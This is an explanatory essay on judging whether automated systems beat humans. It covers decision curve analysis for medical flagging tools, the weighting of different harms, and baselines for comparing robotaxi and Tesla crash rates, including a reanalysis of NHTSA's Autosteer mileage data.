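Medical software that flags patients who may have a disease involves a similar trade-off. Flagging more people usually means fewer missed cases but more false alarms. To compare the two, an evaluator needs to know how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, showed how to get this number from a question that a doctor or patient can answer: how likely would the disease have to be before you would act, for example by doing a biopsy?

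Call that probability $p$. For a patient whose risk is exactly $p$, acting and waiting are equally good. Acting has a probability $p$ of catching a real case, with benefit $B$, and a probability $1-p$ of putting a healthy person through the procedure, with harm $H$. If the two balance, then

$$pB = (1-p)H, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. For him, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.2 divided by 0.8 is one quarter.

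The *net benefit* of a test or system uses this ratio to convert false alarms into the same unit as cases found:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

True positives are patients the system flags who have the disease, false positives are patients it flags who don't, and $n$ is the total number of patients. A net benefit of 0.02 is as good as finding 20 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

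In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, clinicians working alone find 30 cases and raise 60 false alarms. With a new system, they find 40 cases and raise 200 false alarms. The last three columns show the net benefit per 1,000 patients for three values of $p$.

| | Cases found | False alarms | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 6.7% | $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 30 | 60 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
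| With the system | 40 | 200 | 29.5 | 25.7 | 17.8 |

The system finds ten more cases but raises 140 more false alarms, or 14 for each extra case. The two options are therefore equally good for a doctor who would do at most 15 biopsies to find one cancer ($p$ ≈ 6.7%). A doctor who would do up to 20 ($p$ = 5%) should prefer the system, and one who would do no more than ten ($p$ = 10%) should not.

This is the net-effect equation for two kinds of error, with the harm of a missed case set at 1 and the harm of a false alarm at $p/(1-p)$. A plain count of errors gives both kinds the same weight, which amounts to setting $p$ at 50%, as if nobody should do a biopsy until cancer is more likely than not. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have cancer. The clinicians make 80 errors alone (20 missed cases and 60 false alarms) and 210 with the system, so a plain count makes the system look much worse.

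The same system can be worth using in one clinic and not in another. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula in terms of how common the disease is, the share of cases the system finds and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. If the two shares stay the same but only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the system finds four more cases than the clinicians alone and raises about 144 more false alarms. The value of $p$ at which the two options tie then falls to about 2.7%, so a doctor whose $p$ is 5% should now reject the system. An evaluation from a specialist hospital, where many patients are ill, may therefore overstate the benefit of a system intended for family doctors.

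People may disagree about $p$, but the evaluator can calculate the net benefit for every reasonable value and see whether the better option changes, as Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) explain in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*. Their example has 100 men with a raised level of a protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumor. Doing a biopsy on everyone finds all 25 tumors but gives 75 men a needless biopsy. Using an additional blood test to decide who gets a biopsy would reduce the needless biopsies to 50 but miss three tumors. Doing a biopsy on everyone is better if $p$ is below about 11%, and using the blood test is better above that.

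They suggest that a urologist might consider anything from 5% to 20% reasonable. One argument for the lower limit is that about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and a man's risk of aggressive cancer should be higher than that to justify a biopsy. At the upper limit, few patients with a risk above 20% would refuse a biopsy. Since 11% lies inside this range, the blood test suits some patients and not others. The answer to the complaint is good because people who disagree about $p$ can often still agree about a system, and if they can't, they at least know which judgment divides them.

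The formula rests on assumptions that automation can break. It gives each false alarm the same weight, but clinicians who get 200 of them may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, and would then miss some of the 40 cases too. The extra cases the system finds may also be milder than those doctors already found. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people act on the result, and they recommend studies of what doctors do and how patients fare. If the system produces a risk score, a bad result at $p$ = 10% may mean only that the alarm goes off too easily, so the clinic should try a higher setting before it gives up on the system.

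### Dollars, life-years and near misses

When automation affects more than two kinds of error, evaluators often convert them all into money, as the Federal Highway Administration did for red-light cameras. Kahane and Dang did this roughly for antilock brakes. Crashes in the United States cost $231 billion in 2000, counting medical care, lost work, insurance and legal costs, delays and damage. About half of this, equal to $133 billion in 2006 prices, came from property damage, minor injuries and people who were in crashes but unhurt. Kahane and Dang assumed that the brakes cut those costs by 7% and had no effect on deaths or more serious injuries.

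The saving is $9.3 billion over the life of one year's new vehicles. Because most of it comes years after the buyer has paid for the brakes, they discounted it to $7.6 billion at 3% a year and $6.0 billion at 7%. Fitting the brakes to 17 million vehicles at $382 each costs about $6.5 billion. They concluded that the benefits at least matched the costs. That is a little generous, because the benefits are smaller than the costs at the 7% rate, and the calculation leaves out fuel and repairs. But the brakes may well prevent some serious injuries too.

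The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the brakes have no effect on deaths and serious injuries. If the cost of these had risen by 2%, the pessimistic end of the interval for fatal crashes in cars, the yearly saving would drop by $2.7 billion before discounting. Even at the 3% discount rate, the remaining saving would be worth only $5.4 billion, less than the price of the brakes.

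Converting errors to dollars involves judgments about whose losses matter. In Kahane and Dang's figures, the cost of a death includes things like hospital bills and lost work, but not grief or the years of life themselves. Because lost work is included, a well-paid person's death costs more than a retired person's. And since everything is in dollars, enough dented bumpers can outweigh a death. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives, rejected that kind of trade when a crash is unavoidable. Its rules require the car to accept property damage if this prevents injury to a person.

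Health economists often use the *quality-adjusted life year* instead. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poorer health counts as a fraction, and death counts as 0. If a broken hip lowers someone's health from 1 to 0.7 for two years, the loss is 0.6 quality-adjusted life years. The unit puts deaths, injuries and illness on one scale, and it doesn't depend on what anyone earns.

Counting healthy life-years makes the result depend on the victims' age and health. If a 20-year-old has 60 healthy years left and an 80-year-old has eight, then a system that prevents the death of one 20-year-old and causes the deaths of seven 80-year-olds counts as an improvement, because it saves 60 years and loses 56. Saving someone with a long-term disability also counts for less if the people who set the weights rated a year with that disability below a year in full health. Some people accept this because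 the young have more to lose. Others think each death should count the same. The German commission prohibited cars from choosing between victims by age, sex or physical condition. Its rule applied to how cars are programmed, not to how deaths are counted afterward, but a regulator who agreed with it would find it awkward to approve a car on the basis of life-years.

A scale that counts only actual injuries gives no weight to errors that have hurt nobody yet, such as Waymo's failures to wait for school buses. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that these are real safety incidents. It is better to weight each error by the probability that it injures someone, multiplied by how bad the injury would be. If one illegal pass in 50,000 hits a child, 5,000 passes count as a tenth of a collision with a child. Nobody knows that probability well for driverless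 cars, but giving a rough estimate with a wide range is more honest than assuming it is zero.

Evaluators can handle these disagreements by first publishing the counts for each severity, then applying several scales and calculating the weight at which the verdict would change. For the hypothetical clinic, that weight was 14 false alarms per case. Readers can then compare it with the weight they would choose, and they need to argue about it only if it falls within the range where reasonable people disagree.

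### When the people harmed are not the people helped

A system can pass on every one of these scales and still leave some people worse off. The German commission's basic standard for automated cars is that a government shouldn't license them unless they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, "a positive balance of risks." If the balance is positive, the commission accepts that some accidents will remain. But it also asks for cars that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. When a crash is unavoidable, the commission forbids sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

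Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that a *positive risk balance* is necessary but not enough. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thinks the car might be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. In another of their examples, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They want developers to minimize the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, even if this means a smaller reduction in overall harm. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission report went further and recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before.

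*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that research on how automated cars should weigh safety against speed has mainly considered risk to the car itself. A developer who tuned a car with the same focus could unintentionally make it safer for passengers and more dangerous for everyone else without noticing, especially if the company's headline figure added together harm to both groups.

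The reply is that people also die while the technology is delayed. Koopman and Widen attribute this reply to Kalra and Groves, who argued in 2017 that the technology should go on the road as soon as it reduces harm overall. In Goodall's example, a government that bans the car protects 100 pedestrians and lets 1,000 occupants die. To justify the ban by weighting deaths, the government would have to count a pedestrian's death as more than ten times as bad as an occupant's. Hardly anyone would defend that weight, so the objection has to be that some transfers of risk are wrong whatever the total. That view is respectable, and people hold it in everyday life. Koopman and Widen note that a driver who has saved many lives is still guilty if he kills someone by running a red light.

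The strength of the objection depends partly on whether the two groups are different people. If everyone in a town rides in cars and walks about as much as everyone else, each person's risk of death goes down, and each would have reason to accept the car in advance. If the pedestrians are mostly people too poor, too young or too frail to drive, they take on extra risk for other people's benefit. Goodall's totals would be the same for both towns.

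Whether the developer could fix the problem matters just as much. The example compares this car with no car, but a real developer can often change the software, or keep the car off streets with many pedestrians until it improves. If a fix is cheap and quick, the net gain does not justify the 100 deaths, but the case for accepting the car is much stronger when no fix is foreseeable.

Antilock brakes are a useful test of the rule that no group may lose, because they moved risk from people outside the car to its occupants. Kahane and Dang cite a 1996 study by the insurers' institute, IIHS, of fatal crashes in the mid-1990s. Cars with the brakes were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants, and less likely to be in crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in cars without the brakes. The brakes would have failed a strict reading of the European recommendation, since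 car occupants were worse off, but passed a rule that protects only vulnerable road users. The second result seems better, because most of the people who took on the extra risk had bought the car or chosen to ride in it, though few of them can have known about the risk.

A strict rule that no group may end up worse off also gets harder to satisfy as the groups get smaller. Among dozens of groups, such as older cyclists at night or road workers in the rain, at least one will probably end up worse off, if only by chance. An evaluator would do better to name a few groups in advance, based on factors such as their exposure and whether they have any say, and report the harm to each alongside the total.

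Part of Koopman and Widen's argument is a prediction about the public rather than a moral claim. They report a 2018 survey in which people might tolerate automated cars that were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at about a hundred times. In Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman cited Cruise, a robotaxi company that had to stop operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although its own data suggested a large net gain in safety. Cruise isn't a clean test, since California's regulator also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. A developer that publishes only a net figure gives pedestrians little evidence of whether its cars have made walking safer.

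## Choosing the human baseline

"Safer than a human driver" could mean safer than the average driver, including drunk drivers, or safer than a careful driver in a new car. A robotaxi can meet the first standard but not the second. Nobody can observe how people would have driven a robotaxi's exact trips, so the human baseline has to come from other people on other trips. An evaluator must choose which drivers, cars, roads and hours to include, and define what counts as a crash.

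### Which people and which cars

Waymo's researchers distinguish two kinds of question (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*). The first, about the "status quo", is how the machine compares with everyone now driving in the area, including people who speed or drive after drinking. The second, about expectations, is whether it drives as well as a good driver should.

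Suppose that in one city people drive a tenth of all miles drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. They crash 22 times per million miles in that state and twice per million miles otherwise, so the average is 4. A self-driving car that crashes 3 times per million miles has 25% fewer crashes than the average driver and 50% more than an alert one. It reduces crashes if it replaces a representative sample of all driving, and reduces them a lot if it mostly carries people who would otherwise have driven drunk. It adds crashes if its passengers would otherwise have been alert drivers.

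The average driver is much easier to measure than an ideal one. Goodall has estimated a crash rate for a "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" driver. He adjusted the overall crash rate using estimates of how much lacking each of these qualities raises the odds of a crash, which he took from studies that record ordinary people driving. Waymo uses a similar ideal driver when it tests how well its software avoids collisions, but says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for that driver because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

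Professional drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers there. If most robotaxi passengers would otherwise have called an Uber, ride-hail drivers are the right baseline for measuring the net effect. Waymo objects that no public source gives crashes and miles for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

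The choice of comparison cars matters because newer ones have safety features such as emergency braking. A comparison with all cars on the road shows what happens if the machine replaces today's traffic. A comparison with new cars shows whether the computer driver improves on the safety of an ordinary new car, and so can reveal the "risk subsidy" that Koopman and Widen describe. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made both comparisons using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers overall, and 86% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. For injury claims, the figures were 92% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers overall. That difference matters little beside Waymo's lead, but it could matter a great deal if a company claimed only a 20%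 improvement.

### Which roads, hours and crashes

Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that people use mostly on freeways will look safer than it is when compared with an average for all roads. Crash rates also vary within a city. Scanlon and his Waymo colleagues describe a driverless fleet that began in parts of San Francisco where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the service opened commercially, the fleet moved toward denser areas, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was more than 30% above the county average. Using the county average throughout would have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later. Late-night driving is also riskier than daytime driving, but the public mileage figures are annual averages, so evaluators usually can't compare the fleet with people driving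 at the same hours.

The definition of a crash can matter more than any of this. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of property damage crashes or 32% of injury crashes to the police. By contrast, companies with driverless cars had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA until June 2025. In an early Waymo study, 48% of the company's crashes changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

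Comparing those reports with police records makes the machine look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) wrote that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were "four times worse" than humans, but the crashes it described included cars reversing into objects at 1 and 2 mph, which few people would report to the police. An evaluator can correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count or by removing machine crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Waymo mainly uses the first method, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) uses the second.

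### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent NHTSA about Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged.

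The three researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. They counted the 80 crashes they marked "yes" and the 79 they marked "maybe", which together made up 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

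For the human baseline, they used police-reported crashes in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the years when Waymo ran driverless cars there. They left out freeways, which the driverless cars didn't use at the time. The calculation is then short:

| | Vehicles in crashes | Miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
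| Human drivers | about 900,000 | 222 billion | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The weak point is the judgment about which crashes a person would report. Waymo's rate would have been about 83% higher than the human rate if Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 definite cases. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes, so the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable. Adding back that share of Waymo's dismissed crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

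Waymo's cars also differ from human drivers in the kinds of crashes they have. They ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. They were struck from behind 40% less often, but the interval runs from a 65% fall to a 3% rise, so there may be little or no improvement. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate. That estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so it is very uncertain whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous for cyclists.

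### Waymo's own figures

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, and Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's mileage from it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crash types without using mileage, summarizes the Waymo study's results. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell clearly.

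Waymo now applies the same method to newer data on its website. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with its human baseline for the same cities, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (about three, where the baseline predicts 58). Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate result for fatal crashes, which are too rare to test at this mileage. It counted nine injury crashes involving cyclists where the baseline predicts 65, which is far stronger evidence than the three crashes in the institute's study. About half of all the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which were only 48% below the baseline.

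Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. This raises the human baseline from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, so the correction increases the estimated reduction from 74% to 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. It does not correct the baselines for airbag crashes or serious injuries for underreporting.

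The institute's figure for injury crashes is an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's, but the rates behind it are less than half as high:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts every alleged injury in its cars' crashes and adjusts the human rate upward. Teoh and colleagues drop the trivial cases from Waymo's count and leave the human rate unadjusted. The results agree because each method treats Waymo and human drivers in roughly the same way. Combining Waymo's rate from one row with the human rate from the other would give a reduction of 93% or 55%, depending on which rates were combined.

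### San Francisco and Austin

The two sources disagree much more about individual cities:

| City | All reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −78% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −75% | −90% |
| Austin | +3% | none in 0.56 million miles | −84% |

San Francisco is Waymo's worst large city in the first column and its best in the last. Most of the difference comes from the human baseline. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself at the time. Waymo uses data for the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which produces a baseline of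 6.71.

Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the institute's San Francisco baseline from 1.27 to only about 1.87. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction brings the institute's baselines almost exactly to Waymo's. The choice of area therefore makes little difference in those two cities but a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's baseline is probably closer to the driving its cars replace. However, that baseline relies on the company's own method of weighting the streets, and an outside group should repeat the work.

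The 35% figure may also reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable, as Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested, and the institute's data support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area, 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. Bay Area police may record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look better in the first column. Arizona's lower threshold for reporting damage, $300 instead of $1,000, may explain part of the gap with Phoenix, but it doesn't explain the gap with Los Angeles, which has the same threshold as San Francisco.

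Waymo's Austin result is too uncertain to show whether its driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The cars had two reportable crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city.

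### What the independent study leaves open

Some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it, is explained by Waymo cars that crashed with nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's driverless crashes, 31 were empty. Crashes with empty cars involved a known or possible injury 19% of the time, compared with 45% for crashes with occupied cars. If the 45% rate had applied to the empty cars too, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo also points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

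It is less clear whether the public should count that part as a benefit. Fewer people in cars does mean fewer people hurt, but Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could lose this advantage by adding traffic. At 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased, which is a lot of driving even with empty trips between passengers.

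A more serious criticism is that Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. Companies can black out parts of the crash reports, and some descriptions were blank. Cruise signed a consent order with NHTSA in 2024 for failing to report its pedestrian crash fully. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. It would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to produce the institute's result by exaggeration alone, which seems unlikely for a fleet this visible. An auditor could settle the question by checking a sample of trip records.

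Voluntary publication creates another bias, because a company with a good safety record has more reason to publish its mileage. Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate its crash rate without comparable mileage. Their result applies to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general.

The study also ends in December 2024, before Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones and much of its growth. It doesn't match the Waymo and human crashes by hour or exact street. Of the Waymo crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, and nearly half were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8%. These differences could push the result in either direction. The baseline is the average driver, so a careful driver can't conclude from the study that riding in a Waymo is safer than driving. IIHS president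 David Harkey limited his own conclusion to safety "on a limited scale" and said the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and the car industry met in Washington to agree on how to do such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the resulting fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). Its authors include employees of Waymo and Cruise, as well as two of the three researchers behind the institute's Waymo study, so the companies helped to write the rules for judging them. But one rule works against the companies, since it says that if a bias remains, the evaluator should test how much it matters or choose the method that makes the automated car look less safe.

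The first recommendation is to count the same kinds of crashes and exposure for human drivers as for the automated fleet, and to count them in the same units. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts a crash each time one of its cars is in one, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make an average fleet look nearly 80% worse than human drivers.

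According to the checklist, a fleet with fewer minor crashes will not necessarily have fewer severe ones, since the two can have different causes. Even comparing an objective event such as a tow can mislead, because a driverless car may need a tow after a light knock to a sensor that an ordinary car doesn't have.

Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. One system might go 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers go 750,000, and another might go 500,000 where human drivers go 250,000. Both add 250,000 miles between crashes, but the first cuts crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

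The remaining recommendations are mostly about openness. Researchers should describe the data, the system and each decision well enough for someone else to repeat the work, and draw only conclusions that the design can support. An international standard based partly on the checklist is in preparation. Following the checklist makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't guarantee a correct result.

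### Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on most kinds of road. Like the older, simpler Autopilot, it is a Level 2 system that a human driver must supervise. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer. That November, Tesla revised its method to leave out Autopilot, and the claim became seven times safer, or about 85% fewer crashes.

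Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing. The largest error was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar device had fired, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison behind the tenfold claim using airbag crashes for both groups, and found that Teslas went about three times as far between crashes as the average car. He cautioned that even this didn't show that FSD was three times safer, because other flaws remained.

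The comparison also depends on the age of the cars. Teslas on US roads are 4.1 years old on average, and all US vehicles 12.8 years. It depends too on how long after the driver takes over a crash still counts. Tesla includes a crash if FSD was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The wider window will include some crashes that the system had nothing to do with, but the narrower one can miss crashes where the system left the driver in a bad situation. NHTSA studied 55 crashes in which drivers had unintentionally switched off Autopilot's steering, and 12 of them happened at least five seconds after the steering went off.

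Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these points in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Markey's office (2026). They also noted that Tesla misses crashes when a damaged car can't send data. The human crash figures come from police reports, which don't depend on the car, so the comparison makes Tesla look safer than it is. The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims, and urged it to require companies to disclose their mileage and the method behind any public safety claim. Tesla had by then already given the figures to Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026).

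Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but it has published its reasons for the method. It says it considered three federal sources and chose the tow-away data as the closest match to its own count of major collisions, because one of the others contains mostly crashes with only property damage and the other contains only fatal crashes. However, the same federal data identify the crashes in which airbags deployed, which are a closer match. Using all tow-away crashes would be a reasonable second choice if that information weren't available.

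Tesla also argues that the comparison with the US average is secondary, and that the most direct test compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves. This is a better baseline because the cars are more alike, the definition of a crash is the same, and both groups lose data when a connection fails. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, gives the results for North America. Depending on the type of road, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as emergency braking. They went roughly 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions, so Tesla's preferred comparison doesn't support a claim of seven or ten times as far.

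Even this comparison measures FSD with a person supervising it, and that person prevents some of the crashes. Drivers also decide when to switch it on, and Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult maneuvers. If people take over when the road gets hard, more of the dangerous miles count as manual driving. The five-second window makes this worse if a crash six seconds after a takeover counts as a manual one. Tesla owners can learn from the result that crashes are less common while FSD is on and someone is watching it, but not how many crashes there would be if they stopped watching.

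### A short test for "safer than humans"

A reader can check most claims of this kind with six questions:

1. Who is the human? The average driver is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, and the alert driver for a careful person deciding whether to ride in one.
2. Does the same event count as a crash on both sides, and do both sides count vehicles?
3. Are the cars of similar age, and did they drive on the same kinds of road at similar hours?
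4. Was a person supervising, and who chose when to turn the system on?
5. Who holds the crash records and the mileage, and has anyone outside the company repeated the calculation?
6. How wrong would the shakiest number have to be to erase the advantage?

The last question is useful because every comparison gets something wrong. A claim is fairly safe if it would be wrong only if the company had invented two-thirds of its miles. If one change in the definition of a crash removes most of the advantage, the reader has reason to wait for a better study.

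## Measuring exposure

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and evaluators usually know the crash count much more accurately than the mileage. Crashes leave evidence such as police reports and deployed airbags. No one files a report for miles driven without incident, so mileage tends to come from odometer readings taken for another purpose or from the company that sells the system. The US regulator once tried to measure the effect of Tesla's steering software, but the mileage data were too incomplete to show whether crashes went up or down.

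### The missing miles behind a 40% claim

Autosteer is the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Many Teslas got it as a software update after October 2015, so the same cars had driven miles both without it and with it. The regulator, NHTSA, compared those cars' crash rates before and after the update when it closed its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. NHTSA (2017) reported that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation." According to Electrek, the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the result that day, and Tesla cited it again in March 2018 after a driver using Autopilot died in California.

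NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the miles. A Maryland statistics firm requested them under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017, sued that June, and received them 641 days after its request. NHTSA had argued that releasing the data would harm Tesla's competitive position and expose its own internal deliberations. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* reports that the judge thought the investigator seemed to have simply divided airbag deployments by miles.

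To split a car's miles into those driven before and after Autosteer was installed, an analyst needs the odometer reading at installation. Tesla supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) found that these two readings matched for only 13% of the cars. For the rest, the readings differed or at least one was missing.

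| What the data included | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| No reading near installation (NHTSA assumed the car came with Autosteer) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading from after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
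| Other | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

(For 11 cars with no final reading, NHTSA subtracted the installation mileage from zero, which explains the negative number.)

For the cars with a gap, NHTSA left the miles between the two readings out of both the before-installation and after-installation totals. Those miles came to about 59 million, or 2.6 times the miles it counted before installation in that group. For the cars with only a later reading, it counted 15 crashes but no miles before installation, even though the cars that crashed must have been driven.

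Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look higher, and here it mainly raised the "before" rate, for which NHTSA had fewer miles to begin with. If 46 million of the 59 million gap miles were driven before installation and the rest after, the two rates for the whole fleet would have been equal, even without adding any miles for the 15 crashes that had none.

Only the 5,714 cars with exact mileage allow a clean division. Their rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, an increase of 59%. A standard approximation gives the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates:

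$$\frac{64/52.8}{32/42.0} \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/64 + 1/32}} \approx 1.59 \times e^{\pm 0.42}$$

The interval runs from 1.04 to 2.43, or a rise of 4% to 143%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though the true rise could be very small. Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model in which Autosteer multiplied the odds of an airbag crash by 2.4. But in the same model, cars that drove farther were less likely to crash, the opposite of what one would expect. The firm acknowledged that this might mean the data were inaccurate, or that crashed cars had spent time off the road for repairs.

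A better reason to doubt the 59% is that the data include only cars that lasted long enough to get Autosteer. If someone wrecked a Tesla before the update came out, both the car and its crash are missing. If one airbag crash in three destroyed the car, the true number of crashes before Autosteer would be about 48 instead of 32, and the rise would shrink to roughly 6%.

The cars that supposedly came with Autosteer had 0.77 airbag crashes per million miles, almost exactly the rate of the first group before installation, which is also hard to reconcile with a large increase. Adding them to the first group, as the technology site Hackaday did, reduces the rise to about a third, and the interval then includes no change. But three of these cars had crashes recorded as happening before installation, so at least some of them can't have come with Autosteer.

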